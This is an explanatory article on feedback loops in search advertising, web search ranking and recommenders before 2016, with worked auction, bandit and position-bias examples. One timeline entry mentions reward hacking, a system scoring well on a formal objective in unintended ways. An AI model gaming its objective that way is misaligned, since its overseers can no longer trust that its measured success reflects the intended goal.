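# Hidden feedback loops in production machine learning before 2016

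## How a learning system comes to shape its own data

In machine learning, a feedback loop is a cycle in which a system's outputs change its own later inputs, its training data or its measured success. Search engines, advertising systems and news recommenders are prone to such loops because they learn from what people click, and people can click only on what the system has shown them. Engineers who ran these systems described the problem in scattered papers and talks between about 2004 and 2015. Many of their cases concern search advertising, probably because so much money depended on it. *Web-Scale Bayesian Click-Through Rate Prediction for Sponsored Search Advertising* (Graepel, Quiñonero Candela and colleagues, 2010) put search advertising revenue at 25 billion dollars a year or more.

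### Learning from clicks

In supervised learning, the standard way to train a predictive model, an engineer collects examples, each with its correct answer (the "label"), and an algorithm adjusts the model until its predictions are as close to the labels as possible. For a model that recognises objects in photographs, somebody has to write the labels. An ad system can take them from its click log instead. Each time a site shows an ad, it stores the query, the ad, the position on the page and whether the user clicked, which serves as the label. *Ad Click Prediction* (McMahan, Holt and colleagues, 2013) describes Google's ad system as working this way. The model predicts the probability of a click from features of the query and the ad, and it changes a little as new clicks and non-clicks arrive.

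Clicks give a system free labels, but only for the options it chose to show. With photographs, an engineer can test a new model by running it over old pictures, because the correct label for a picture doesn't depend on which model ran first. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012) calls this replaying the data. Replay fails on a click log because, if the new model would have shown a different ad, the log doesn't show whether the user would have clicked on it. *Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (2015) uses the term "bandit feedback" for records that cover only the option the system chose, and treats learning from them as a different problem from supervised learning.

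### The search-ad auction

How much the gap matters depends on how the system chooses what to show. Search engines choose ads by auction, in the few milliseconds after a user types a query. Bottou and colleagues describe the version of this auction that Microsoft's search engine, Bing, started from.

Advertisers bid on keywords, and each bid is the most the advertiser will pay for one click. When a user enters a query, the search engine collects the ads whose keywords match it. A model then estimates the probability that a user will click each ad in a given position and context. The engine multiplies this probability by the bid to get a rank score, which is roughly the money it can expect from showing the ad once, and fills the page to maximize the total score. Each position has a minimum score, called the reserve, that an ad must meet to appear there. The reserve matters most for the "mainline",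 the block of ads directly above the ordinary search results, where users are more likely to notice an ad than in the sidebar.

This example has four ads, a mainline reserve of 0.15, and a minimum of 0.06 to appear at all. Each ad has one click estimate, for the top position, to keep the arithmetic short.

| Ad | Bid per click | Estimated click probability | Rank score | Place | Price per click |
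|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $2.00 | 0.12 | 0.24 | Mainline, first | $1.67 |
| B | $4.00 | 0.05 | 0.20 | Mainline, second | $3.00 |
| C | $1.00 | 0.10 | 0.10 | Sidebar | $0.60 |
| D | $5.00 | 0.01 | 0.05 | Does not appear | – |

The highest bidder's ad does not appear. Prices follow the "generalized second price" rule, under which an advertiser pays the smallest bid that would have left the outcome unchanged. A needs a score of 0.20 to stay level with B, so it pays 0.20 divided by 0.12, or $1.67. No bidder is close behind B, but B must still clear the mainline reserve of 0.15, so it pays 0.15 divided by 0.05, or $3.00.

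Production systems add to this basic design. Bing added relevance and user satisfaction to the score after some advertisers temporarily raised their bids to push irrelevant ads up the page. Google's *About Ad Rank*, a current help page for advertisers, lists expected click rate along with several other factors. It still describes the two thresholds, a low one for appearing anywhere on the page and a higher one for appearing above the results.

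Suppose that D's true click probability is 0.05, and that the estimate of 0.01 comes from 100 early showings that brought one click. About 4 per cent of ads with that true probability would get one click or none in 100 showings. With the correct estimate, D would score 0.25 and take the top position. It stays off the page if the estimate is 0.01, so the log gains no new rows about it and the next round of training produces 0.01 again. (A real model would soften this somewhat, since it also learns from words and advertisers that many ads have in common.) Graepel and colleagues, whose model took over click prediction at Bing in the summer of 2009, made the general point that the predictor's output effectively determines which ads appear in its future training sample.

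### Positive feedback and gain

D's error persists, but it does not grow. In other loops errors do grow, and the usual name for this is positive feedback: a change produces more change in the same direction. "Positive" refers to the direction only and does not mean that the result is good. One line of algebra captures the idea:

$$x_{t+1} = g\,x_t$$

Here $x_t$ is the size of a deviation in round $t$, such as the percentage by which a model overestimates an ad, and the gain $g$ is the factor by which each round multiplies it. Suppose an estimate starts 10 per cent too high. If the gain is 1.1, the error grows to about 26 per cent after ten rounds of retraining and keeps growing. If the gain is exactly 1, the error stays at 10 per cent, as in D's case. If the gain is 0.9, the error shrinks to about 3.5 per cent after ten rounds and eventually disappears.

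Errors can accumulate even in a feedback loop whose gain $g$ is below 1. If every round adds a new error $e$ to what the loop returns, the total error settles at $e/(1-g)$, which is ten times $e$ when the gain is 0.9. At a gain of 1 or more, the total grows without limit.

The gain varies in any real system. An ad that holds the top position on every page cannot climb further, so growth stops there. The ad then has an excellent click record, which may or may not reflect its quality.

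A feedback loop can also oscillate instead of amplifying. *On Calibrated Predictions for Auction Selection Mechanisms* (McMahan and Muralidharan, 2012) gives a small example involving calibration. Predictions are calibrated if, for instance, users click 40 per cent of the time on ads with a predicted click rate of 0.4. In the example, two ads share one prediction, and the engine shows an ad whenever its bid times the prediction is at least 1. The first ad bids 4 and has a true click rate of 0.7, while the second bids 2 and has a true rate of 0.1. If the prediction is 0.7, the engine shows both ads, and their average click rate is 0.4. If an engineer then corrects the prediction to 0.4, the second ad drops out (2 × 0.4 is only 0.8), and the observed rate rises to 0.7. Correcting the prediction again restores the starting point, so the cycle repeats indefinitely. In the recurrence, this is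 a gain of −1 around a midpoint of 0.55. The cycle occurs because each correction changes which ads the next measurement covers. Collecting more data would not help, since the example already assumes that each round yields enough to measure click rates exactly.

### Three loops under one name

People have used "feedback loop" for at least three different troubles.

A system that chooses which ads to show can produce training data that confirm its past choices. The model's estimates determine which ads appear, the log records the results for those ads, and the next estimates are based on that log. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), by Sculley, Holt and colleagues, calls this a "direct feedback loop". *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (2023) defines much the same thing and says the loop is absent if examples enter the training set regardless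 of what the system decided. For example, a spam filter would not have this loop if its engineers labeled a random sample of all incoming mail for training.

A self-amplifying objective is a measure of success that rises because the system acted on it, without any rise in what it was meant to measure. For example, a site might use clicks to measure how useful an ad is, and show the most-clicked ads in larger type. The larger type draws more clicks, which lead to still larger type. The site then can't treat those clicks simply as a sign of usefulness, because it helped produce them. This is true even if its log is complete and accurate, and a model trained on the log might still predict clicks very well. To fix the problem, the site would have to separate the effect of type size from the appeal of the ad, or find another measure. Showing a wider range of ads would not fix it.

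The remaining problem arises between two systems. Sculley and colleagues give the example of a web page on which one system selects products and another selects related reviews. Improving the review system changes which products people click. The product system trains on those clicks, and its new selections then change how people respond to the reviews. They call this a "hidden feedback loop" because the systems influence each other through users, or through a market, and the influence appears in neither system's code, so each team can study its own log carefully and still miss the cause of what it finds.

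One product can have all of these problems at once, which is partly why writers treat them as one. The loops can also be classified in other ways. Bottou's lecture slides, *Learning to Interact*, show three loops around Bing's ad placement, which run through users, advertisers, and the data for click prediction. The 2023 classification sorts loops by where a decision re-enters the process, for instance by changing who comes to the system, what the system can observe about them, or their outcomes. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) restates that scheme and checks it against 27 papers, many of them about fairness. Under it, the site with the growing type would probably count as an "outcome" loop, since the decision affects whether the click occurs. For the engineering cases, though, it is more useful to group loops by what would fix them, because missing data, a bad measure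 and an unnoticed dependence on another team's system each need a different repair.

### Exploration and the contextual bandit

A well-known remedy for missing data is exploration, which means showing some items partly at random to learn about options the system would not otherwise choose. In the simplest version, which *Two big challenges in machine learning* (Bottou, 2015) describes for a recommender, the system nearly always follows its model but occasionally chooses at random.

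In the auction example, the engine could pick one of the four ads at random for the top position on one page in every hundred. D would then appear there about once in 400 page views. After 400,000 page views, it would have 1,000 new showings and about 50 clicks, far too many for the estimate of 0.01 to be right. If the other three estimates are right, this exploration costs about $170 in expected value, because a random ad is worth about four cents less per showing than A. Once D holds the top position, the engine gains one cent a page, which repays the cost within 17,000 page views. If D had really been as poor as its estimate, exploration would have cost about $370 and found no better ad. The engine's data can't show beforehand which case applies. The choice between using the current estimates and spending money to improve them is the exploration–exploitation trade-off.

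This trade-off is studied mathematically as the bandit problem, named after the one-armed bandit, or slot machine. A gambler facing several machines with unknown odds can learn about a machine only by playing it, which uses coins that could have gone into the best machine found so far. In a contextual bandit, the system first receives a context (such as a query), then picks one action (an ad) and observes the reward (a click or none) for that action only. In the terms of Bottou and colleagues, the context comes from outside and does not depend on earlier actions. If today's action can change tomorrow's context, the problem becomes one of reinforcement learning, which is harder. An ad system that annoys its users until they leave changes its future contexts in this way, but the random choices described above would not reveal the effect because they test one page at a time.

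Many logs come from systems that never randomised their choices, so they contain no deliberate exploration. Strehl, Langford and Kakade (2010), in *Learning from Logged Implicit Exploration Data*, developed a way to learn from such logs under certain conditions and tested it on data from an online advertising company. According to Sculley and colleagues, practitioners in 2015 still commonly used ordinary supervised learning even where bandit methods were the theoretically correct choice, because bandit methods did not necessarily scale to the number of possible actions in real products.

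### The cases in order of date

- 2004–2006: Researchers who study web search argue over whether ranking pages by popularity makes popular pages more popular still.
- 2009–2010: Microsoft installs a new click model at Bing, and Graepel and colleagues publish an account of it that includes the warning about future training samples.
- 2010–2011: Researchers at Yahoo use random exploration to build and test a personalised news recommender.
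- 2011–2013: Microsoft randomises parts of its ad system. Bottou and colleagues release the first version of their analysis in September 2012 and a revised one in July 2013.
- 2012–2013: At Google, McMahan and Muralidharan work out how calibration can fail in an auction. A year later McMahan and colleagues note that the "inherent feedback loop" in the live system rules out theoretical guarantees for calibration unless one adds strong assumptions.
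- 2015: Bottou gives a keynote lecture on, among other things, two learning systems that share a page, and Sculley and colleagues count feedback loops among the maintenance costs of machine learning.
- 2016: AI safety researchers list feedback loops among the causes of reward hacking, which means scoring well on a formal objective in a way its designer did not intend, and take their example from ad placement.

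## Search engines and the popularity of web pages, 2004–2006

Web search was one of the first areas where researchers measured a feedback loop. Search engines ranked pages partly by popularity, and people found many pages through search, so a highly ranked page could gain new links that kept its rank high. Critics called the expected result "Googlearchy", the rule of a few heavily linked sites. Between 2004 and 2006, computer scientists disagreed about whether search made popular pages more popular than they would have been without it.

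Google's best-known measure of popularity was PageRank, which counts the links to a page and gives more weight to links from pages with a high PageRank. A page's PageRank is also the probability that an imaginary "random surfer", who follows links at random and occasionally jumps to a random page, is on that page.

### Browsing against searching

In *Impact Of Search Engines On Page Popularity*, Cho and Roy (2004) downloaded 154 websites twice, seven months apart, and counted the links to 7.8 million pages that appeared in both copies. The 20 per cent of pages with the most links at the start gained over 70 per cent of the new links, while the bottom 60 per cent gained almost none.

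That pattern could arise without any search engine, because people also find well-linked pages more often when they browse. The top fifth of pages also gained links more slowly, in proportion to the links they already had, than the fifth below them. Cho and Roy could not switch off the search engines to measure their effect, so they compared two mathematical models.

In both models, a page's quality $Q$ is the probability that an average user who visits it will like it, and its popularity $P$ is the fraction of all $n$ users who currently like it. Every visit is equally likely to come from any user. Popularity then grows as

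$$\frac{dP}{dt} = \frac{V}{n}\,(Q - P)$$

where $V$ is the number of visits per unit of time. Growth stops when $P$ reaches $Q$, because by then everyone has seen the page. The models differ only in $V$:

$$V = r_1 P \ \text{ (browsing)} \qquad\qquad V = r_2 P^{9/4} \ \text{ (searching)}$$

The constants $r_1$ and $r_2$ make the total number of visits to all pages the same in both. In the browsing model, popularity follows an S-curve:

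$$P(t) = \frac{Q}{1 + \left(\frac{Q}{P_0} - 1\right)e^{-(r_1/n)\,Q\,t}}$$

with $P_0$ the popularity at the start.

The exponent 9/4 in the search model is the product of two measured exponents, both 3/2. Logs from the search engine AltaVista suggested that clicks are inversely proportional to a result's rank to the power 3/2, so the second result gets about 35 per cent as many clicks as the first. A crawl of about 100 million pages showed that a page's rank is inversely proportional to its PageRank to the power 3/2. If one page has a popularity of 0.9 and another 0.1, the first gets 9 times as many visits when users browse and 140 times as many when they search. The steep fall in clicks has lasted. The AltaVista rule gives the top five results 88 per cent of clicks on a page of ten, and *You are how (and where) you search?*, an analysis of more recent browsing records, puts their share at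 around 90 per cent.

Cho and Roy applied their browsing and search models to an excellent page ($Q = 1$) that one user in 100 million likes at the start. The page became popular in under 25 time units when users found pages by browsing, and in 1,650 when they found them by searching. A page that needed one year to become popular without search engines would therefore need 66 years with them. Frieze et al. (2007), in *The Influence of Search Engines on Preferential Attachment*, cite this estimate as a delay by a factor of over 60.

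Both models contain positive feedback. An unknown page grows by a constant percentage each period under browsing, while under searching the percentage starts near zero and rises with popularity, so the page spends nearly all of its 1,650 time units close to its starting point. The result is therefore extremely sensitive to the page's initial popularity. With Cho and Roy's other settings unchanged, a page that one user in 10 million likes at the start needs about 93 time units to become popular under searching. If one user in a million likes it, it needs about 5, compared with 18 under browsing. Cho and Roy checked their browsing model against the growth of Google's audience, and the fit gave Google a starting popularity of one user in 200,000, from which their search model would have made it popular sooner.

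The search model also makes a page's popularity grow unrealistically fast once it starts to rise. If 25 time units are a year, a page that has waited 66 years goes from one user in ten to nearly all users in less than ten seconds. No search engine of 2004 could have updated its rankings that fast. The model gives good reason to expect some delay for unknown pages, but the figure of 66 years is an unreliable estimate.

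### Promoting unknown pages at random

If new pages stay unknown because nobody sees them, a search engine can show them to some users anyway. In *Shuffling a Stacked Deck* (2005), Pandey, Roy and colleagues, including Cho, worked out how often it should do so. They took their model of popularity from the 2004 paper.

In the scheme of Pandey and colleagues, the engine collects the pages that none of its monitored users has visited into a shuffled pool and ranks all other pages by popularity. The $k-1$ most popular pages keep the top positions. For each later position, the engine takes the next page from the pool with probability $r$ and otherwise takes the next most popular page. Pandey and colleagues recommended $r = 0.1$ with $k$ equal to 1 or 2. Setting $k = 2$ protects the top result, so a search for "Carnegie Mellon" still returns the university's home page first.

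The test used a simulated community with 10,000 pages about one topic and 1,000 users, who made 1,000 visits a day in total. The search engine could observe 100 of the users. Pages lasted 1.5 years on average, and whenever one disappeared, an unknown page of equal quality took its place. Page quality ranged from near zero to 0.4, with few good pages and many poor ones.

Their main measure was quality per click, the average quality of the pages that users visit over a long period. It reflects the harm of promoting unknown pages as well as the benefit, since every unknown page on the list pushes an established one down. With the recommended settings and $k = 2$, the top result gets about 39 per cent of clicks, and a tenth of the rest go to untested pages. Untested pages therefore get about 61 clicks a day, in a community where about 18 new pages appear daily.

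Pandey and colleagues found that 10 per cent randomness brought most of the available gain in quality per click, as long as promotion started near the top of the list. Promoting only unvisited pages worked better than promoting pages regardless of their history. The scheme kept its advantage when they varied the number of pages from 1,000 to a million, the number of users from 100 to a million, and the average life of a page from six months to four and a half years. Random promotion brought no benefit where an average page had 1,000 visits a day, because users discovered the good pages anyway. When users divided their time between searching and browsing, it did at least as well as strict ranking at every mixture.

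All of this assumes that the problem exists in the form Cho and Roy described, in which everyone interested in a topic sends the same query and sees the same list, apart from the random promotions.

Pandey and colleagues also ran a small live trial that did not depend on those assumptions. They built a website of jokes and quotations, advertised it for 45 days, and randomly divided the 962 volunteers it attracted into two groups. Both groups could choose from the same 1,000 items at any time, and each new item lasted 30 days. The first group saw items ranked by the number of "funny" votes from its own members. For the second group, the site inserted all unseen items from position 21 onwards, in a different random order for each user. Over the last 15 days, the share of votes that were "funny" was about 60 per cent higher in the second group.

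The result is encouraging, but the comparison somewhat favoured promotion. When items had equal votes, the site put the older ones first, so under strict ranking a new item started behind every other item without votes. Each ranking method had only one run, and popularity rankings can differ between runs by chance alone. The trial also departed from the recommended design by placing new items in a solid block below the twentieth place.

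Pandey and colleagues pointed out that even the owner of a large search engine could not have run a clean test on the live web, because each ranking has lasting effects on links and visits, which then affect whatever the engine tries next. They also thought that standard reinforcement learning would require too many resources at the scale of the web. Researchers at Yahoo later used bandit algorithms, which are related to reinforcement learning, to choose news stories.

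### Less concentration than the model predicts

The search model also makes a prediction about traffic that researchers could check without an experiment. *Topical interests and the mitigation of search engine bias* (Fortunato, Flammini and colleagues, 2006) uses data on 28,164 websites, 26,124 of them picked at random and the rest from the sites with the highest traffic. The link counts came from Yahoo, and each site's share of page views came from Alexa, a company that recorded the browsing of people who had installed its toolbar.

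They also remeasured the two relationships behind Cho and Roy's exponent. For clicks against rank, they found an exponent of 1.6, close to the earlier 1.5. For rank against PageRank, they found 1.1 instead of Cho and Roy's 1.5, because they fitted the great majority of pages and not just those with high PageRank. Multiplying the two gives an overall exponent of about 1.8. Since average PageRank is roughly proportional to the number of links, each overall exponent can be used to predict how much more traffic a site with 100 times as many links should get.

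| | Exponent | Traffic with 100 times the links |
|---|---|---|
| Browsing model | 1 | 100 times |
| Search model, Fortunato and colleagues' measurements | 1.8 | about 4,000 times |
| Search model, Cho and Roy's measurements | 2.25 | about 32,000 times |
| Observed | about 0.8 | about 40 times |

The observed exponent fits only part of the data, because traffic levelled off among the most heavily linked sites. Even so, the search model's predictions were wrong by a factor of a hundred or more at this distance.

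Fortunato and colleagues attributed the gap to the variety of what people search for. Cho and Roy's model in effect ranks all pages in one list, but a real query matches only a small fraction of the web. If a query matches one page in 1,000 at random, the page ranked 500th on the whole web by PageRank has, on average, only half a page above it in the results, so it has a good chance of coming first whenever it appears. In Fortunato and colleagues' simulations, if queries match a fraction $h$ of all pages, the top $1/h$ pages receive about the same number of clicks each, whatever their PageRank. With $h$ at one in 1,000, the most popular page gets about as many clicks as the 900th.

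Real queries vary enormously in how many pages they match. Fortunato and colleagues measured this variation for 200,000 AltaVista queries and used the distribution in a simulation with a million pages. The resulting curve matched the observed traffic over four orders of magnitude, including the levelling off at the top. They had to extrapolate from a million pages to the roughly ten billion on the web, and they assumed that a page's relevance to a query is independent of its PageRank.

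The data also have weaknesses. Alexa's toolbar users may not be typical web users, and its traffic figures covered whole sites, while the link counts covered only each site's main page. This mismatch probably doesn't explain why the observed exponent is lower than the search model predicts. If heavily linked sites also have more pages, counting the traffic to all of those pages makes the observed exponent too high.

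### Why the results differ

The two papers examined different parts of the loop, in which links bring traffic and traffic leads to new links. Fortunato and colleagues measured how traffic varies with links, across all topics and at one point in time. Cho and Roy used crawls to measure the growth in links that the whole cycle produced, but they did not determine how much of it search engines had caused. Their 66-year figure came from a model that they justified by considering a single query, such as "XML".

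The disagreement mostly disappears for a single query. Fortunato and colleagues still assumed that results are ranked by PageRank and that clicks fall steeply down each list, so a new introduction to XML would still start thousands of places down in their model. They added that a page on an obscure subject can rank first for the few people who search for it, and that enough people search for obscure subjects to change the totals.

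Fortunato and colleagues also concluded that search gives new sites a better chance than browsing alone would. The evidence for this is weaker because it depends on the difference between exponents of 0.8 and 1, and the 1 comes from the random surfer model, which assumes that users choose links at random. According to *Ranking using Indiana University's user traffic* (2008), a blog post about a conference talk, Mark Meiss and colleagues recorded real traffic at a university and found that PageRank predicted the traffic of the most popular sites poorly. Users strongly preferred some links to others, so browsing without search engines might have produced an exponent other than 1.

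Variety in what people want does not always spread traffic more evenly. Germano, Gómez and Le Mens (2019), in *The Few-get-richer*, studied popularity rankings of items that fall into a few classes, such as left-leaning and right-leaning news sources. The fewer items a class had, the larger its share of all traffic. Presumably, people who want a small class have few items to choose from, so their clicks are concentrated on those items and push them up everyone's list.

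### An experiment with eight histories

Neither side could rerun the history of the web with a different ranking. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) describes an experiment that did something similar with music. On a website with 48 songs by unknown bands, 14,341 visitors, most of them young Americans, could listen to, rate and download songs. A fifth of the visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs. The site randomly assigned the others to eight separate "worlds", where they could also see how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Every download count started at zero.

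In their first experiment, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. In the second, they appeared in a single column with the most downloaded at the top, much like search results. *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* (Salganik and Watts, 2009) gives the figures. The Gini coefficient in the last row measures inequality between songs. It is 0 if all songs have equal downloads and nearly 1 if one song has them all.

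| In the eight worlds | Random order | Sorted by downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a visitor plays the top song | about 20% | almost 50% |
| Chance that a visitor plays a middling song | about 7% | about 5% |
| Gini coefficient | 0.28–0.42 | 0.45–0.56 |

The Gini coefficient was only 0.19 among visitors to the second experiment who saw no download counts. Showing people what others had chosen made success more unequal. It also made success harder to predict, since the same song could do well in one world and badly in another. Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its share of downloads among the visitors who saw no counts. By that measure, the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the rest.

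The effect of sorting is less certain than the effect of the counts. The second experiment changed the layout as well as the order, and 74 per cent of its visitors were female, compared with 36 per cent in the first. It also showed the counts and the sorted order together, whereas a search engine shows only an order. Most importantly for the dispute about search, everyone chose from the same 48 songs. The website therefore resembled one query with one list of results, the case where Cho and Roy's argument is strongest, so it could not test whether varied queries weaken the loop.

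Salganik and Watts repeated the sorted version with 2,930 people who were older and more international. Inequality was about the same, but outcomes differed less between worlds, although only two worlds had download counts, so the comparison is limited. They suspected the difference shrank because the new participants played about seven songs each instead of three or four, which made good songs less likely to go unnoticed. Random promotion is meant to have the same effect.

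In *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts (2008) inverted the popularity ranking of songs in a music market with 12,207 participants and let some participants choose from the false list. The inversion did not last for the market as a whole, but for most songs the false popularity became real over time. Anyone who saw only the later download counts for those songs would have mistaken the effect of the intervention for public taste.

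## Ad ranking that confirms its own past choices

Salganik and Watts had to falsify a list to make unpopular songs look popular, but an ad system can produce a false ranking by itself if its model slightly misjudges how much an ad's place on the page contributes to its clicks. Bottou constructed a small example of this for his keynote at a machine learning conference in 2015. He invented the numbers but used a common click model.

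### One click curve for every page

Because clicks fall steeply from the top of a page downwards, a system that learns from them has to separate the appeal of an item from the position effect, the part of its click rate that is due to where it stands. If the separation fails, the estimates suffer from "position bias". The model in the example separates the two by multiplication:

$$P(\text{click}) = F(\text{position}) \times G(\text{context}, \text{item})$$

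Bottou calls $F$ the click curve and $G$ the item's clickability. This form is convenient because the engine can sort the items by $G$ and fill the page from the top. Without it, an engine with ten ads and four places might have to compare 5,040 arrangements. The form also suits auction theory, and there are easy ways to estimate both factors.

The weakness is that $F$ is the same for every context. In Bottou's example, the true position effect in context C1 is 0.8 for the top position and 0.2 for the one below, while in context C2 it is 0.6 and 0.4. C1 might be a search for a particular company, where few people look past the top ad, and C2 might be a search by people who compare offers. Each context has two items of its own, with true clickabilities of 0.12 and 0.10.

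Bottou assumes only that the model's single curve lies between the true ones. For illustration, suppose the curve stays fixed at 0.7 and 0.3. After each round, the system re-estimates each item's clickability by dividing its observed click rate by the curve's value for its position, then sorts the items again.

| Context | Item on top | Clicks per 1,000 pages (top + below) | Estimated clickability (top, below) | Next round |
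|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Better | 96 + 20 = 116 | 0.137, 0.067 | Same order |
| C1 | Worse | 80 + 24 = 104 | 0.114, 0.080 | Same order |
| C2 | Better | 72 + 40 = 112 | 0.103, 0.133 | Items swap |
| C2 | Worse | 60 + 48 = 108 | 0.086, 0.160 | Items swap |

In C1, the model underestimates how much the top position increases clicks, so it overestimates whichever item is there. If the worse item starts on top, its estimate is 0.08/0.7, or 0.114. The estimate for the better item below is 0.024/0.3, or 0.080, so the order never changes. The error stays the same size from round to round.

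C2 has the opposite problem. The model gives the top position too much credit, so the item there looks worse than it is and drops to second place. Its estimate then rises, and it returns to the top at the next retraining. The better item is on top half the time. (If the system trained on its whole history instead of the latest round, the swaps would become rarer, and the better item would end up on top about 72 per cent of the time. The order in C1 would still never change.)

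The wrong order in C1 loses 12 clicks per 1,000 pages, about 10 per cent of what the right order would bring. The swapping in C2 loses 2 per 1,000 on average, just under 2 per cent. The same curves can produce larger losses. In C1, an item can keep the top position as long as its clickability is more than 58 per cent of its rival's, so an item at 0.08 could stay above one at 0.12, and the page would lose 21 per cent of its clicks.

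An auction makes the starting order matter even more. Suppose the two C1 items are ads with equal bids and the better one is on top. The worse ad's owner can take the top position by bidding slightly more than twice as much for one round, and can keep it after returning to the old bid. The better ad's owner then has to bid 43 per cent more to get it back. The better ad may also drop off the page, since its estimate is only two-thirds of its true value and might no longer meet the reserve.

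### More clicks against random swaps

More data of the same kind would not correct the order in C1. The table already uses exact click probabilities, as if the system had unlimited data for every round, so extra page views would only make the wrong estimates more precise.

Checking the model's predictions would not reveal the problem in C1 either. The model predicts a click rate of 0.7 × 0.114, or 0.08, for the worse item on top, which matches its actual click rate. The prediction for the item below is also exact. Google's usual check, which McMahan and colleagues call progressive validation, compares the model's prediction for each new event with the outcome before training on it. This check would find nothing wrong in C1, even though C1 is the more harmful mistake. It would find an error in C2, where the model predicts a click rate of 0.093 for the item that has just moved to the top and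 the actual rate is 0.06.

Any curve would fit the log from C1. For example, with position effects of 0.5 and 0.5, the estimates would be 0.16 and 0.048, and the predicted click rates would not change. Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke (2025), in *Unidentified and Confounded?*, worked out in general when this happens in "two-tower" models, which are closely related to Bottou's. One neural network scores relevance, another scores position and similar influences, and the model adds the two scores to predict clicks.

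Two positions are linked if some item has appeared in both for the same query. If these links connect all the positions, directly or indirectly, the log determines the position effects, up to a constant that doesn't affect the ranking. In C1, the two positions aren't linked. Hager and colleagues also proved that similar items can link two positions, as identical ones do, if relevance varies smoothly with the items' features. This helps real systems, whose logs contain many similar ads in different places, but the model must still describe users correctly.

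Fitting the curve to the log could even make C1 worse. Only the items in C2 change places, so if the system fitted one curve to several rounds of both contexts, it would learn the curve entirely from C2. The result would be 0.6 and 0.4, which is correct for C2 and would stop the swapping there. In C1, the estimates would move further apart, to 0.133 for the worse item and 0.060 for the better one.

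Random swaps provide the missing information. If the engine shows the two C1 items in random order on 10,000 pages, each item appears in each position about half the time, so the position effect is the same for both. The better item gets about 600 clicks and the worse one about 500, and chance would reverse that order only about once in a thousand such tests. The swaps also make it possible to measure the position effect, because the better item gets four times as many clicks on top as below.

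While the order is wrong, these random pages get more clicks than the ordinary ones, 110 per 1,000 compared with 104. Once the order is right, they get 6 fewer clicks per 1,000 than the ordinary pages.

Mixing a small share of random pages in with the rest would not correct the ranking. If 1 per cent of pages are random and the model keeps its single fixed curve, the combined estimates are 0.114 and 0.081, almost the same as before. About 57 per cent of the pages would have to be random before the better item came out ahead. The engineers can instead fit a separate curve for each context, or give the random pages more influence through importance weighting, which Bottou and colleagues describe. They can also evaluate the model on the random pages alone. *FairJob* (2024), a dataset of online job ads, comes with the advice to calculate performance only on banners that showed the products in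 random positions.

### Position in the production papers

Engineers at Microsoft were using a formula like Bottou's eight years before the keynote. In *Predicting Clicks*, Richardson, Dominowska and Ragno (2007) multiplied the probability that a user sees a given position by the probability that the user clicks the ad once seen. They cited evidence that clicks fall by as much as 90 per cent with position. They assumed that the chance of seeing an ad depends only on its position, not on the ad or its neighbours, and called this a simplification. To measure how that chance varies with position, they suggested showing users the same ad in various positions.

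Richardson and colleagues were mainly concerned with new ads, which have no click record. An ad with a true click rate of 5 per cent needs 1,000 views before its measured rate can be said, with 85 per cent confidence, to be within one percentage point of the true rate. They therefore built a model to predict click rates from the ad's words, its landing page and the record of related ads. They trained and tested it on more than a million ads from 10,000 advertisers, and it reduced prediction error by about 29 per cent compared with giving every ad the average rate. Better first estimates mean that fewer good ads stop being shown after an unlucky start, but they do not correct a mistaken click curve.

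Richardson and colleagues also found signs that the ad system's own choices had shaped their data. Ads with more than 1,000 views had an average click rate over 40 per cent higher than ads with at least 100 views. They explained that the system would not have shown an ad so often if it had rated the ad poorly. When they averaged the click rates for a keyword, they tried giving more weight to ads with many views, since those ads had the most reliable records. This made predictions worse, because ads with many views were better than average.

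The 40 per cent gap is not good evidence of a harmful loop, because a system that correctly drops poor ads would produce the same gap. An ad's high click rate after 1,000 views is also unlikely to be mostly luck. Good ads that the system dropped too early would be evidence of a harmful loop, but the data did not include ads with few views.

Craswell and Taylor (2008), in *An experimental comparison of click position-bias models*, tested the assumption that one curve fits every page by altering the rankings of a major search engine and recording how clicks changed. A simple decline in attention from one position to the next did not explain the data well. For the top few results, a "cascade" model worked best, in which users read from the top and leave as soon as they find a worthwhile result. Under this model, the position effect depends on the other results. For example, 30 per cent of users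 reach the second result if the first satisfies 70 per cent of them, but 80 per cent reach it if the first satisfies only 20 per cent.

That supports Bottou's premise, but not his numbers. The test covered ordinary search results, which get far more clicks than ads. If 12 per cent of users click the top ad and leave, the other 88 per cent still reach the ad below, so a cascade among ads cannot produce a curve as steep as the one in C1. Direct evidence on ads came later, in *Causal Estimation of Position Bias in Recommender Systems Using Marketplace Instruments* (2022), which describes measurements in an ads marketplace where bidding experiments had moved some ads up or down the page. The measurements confirmed that position matters, and according to the paper's discussion, the effect likely differs between groups.

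The model that Bing adopted in 2009 could in principle have represented such differences. The slides *Click Prediction with adPredictor at Microsoft Advertising* (Quiñonero Candela, Graepel and colleagues, 2010) describe the display position as one input among many, with its own weight. By itself, a position weight is another fixed click curve. But Graepel and colleagues also combined simpler inputs into new ones, and combining position with query would allow a different curve for each query. They warned that always choosing the ads with the highest predicted click rates leads to a policy that is only locally optimal and "ignores the long-term benefits of exploring the full ad inventory".

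Their model stored a range of plausible values for each weight, which the slides call a "natural exploration mode". In the slides' example, one ad has 3 clicks from 12 showings and another has 30 from 100. The first ad has a lower average, 25 per cent against 30, but its true rate is much less certain. If the engine drew a plausible rate at random for each ad and showed the ad with the higher one, the first ad would be shown between a third and half of the time.

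McMahan and colleagues at Google also calculated an "uncertainty score" for each prediction, an upper limit on how much one more example could change it. Tracking uncertainty can help control the exploration–exploitation trade-off. To test the score, they replaced the real clicks in a log with simulated ones whose true probabilities they knew. Predictions with high scores had larger errors.

This kind of exploration helps an ad with little data, such as D in the earlier auction example. It would not help in C1, where both items have plenty. After 10,000 pages, their estimates would be 0.114 and 0.080, with standard errors of about 0.004 and 0.005, so random draws from those ranges would almost never reverse the order. The system would be wrong about the click curve, and the standard errors do not account for that mistake.

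### Did anyone measure a runaway ad?

None of these four papers, from Richardson et al. to McMahan et al., reports a measured case in which an early burst of clicks gave an ad lasting dominance. The engineers inferred the loop from how their systems worked.

The inference is sound, but it doesn't show how often the loop kept a worse ad on top or how many clicks were lost as a result. The 10 per cent figure for C1 comes entirely from invented numbers.

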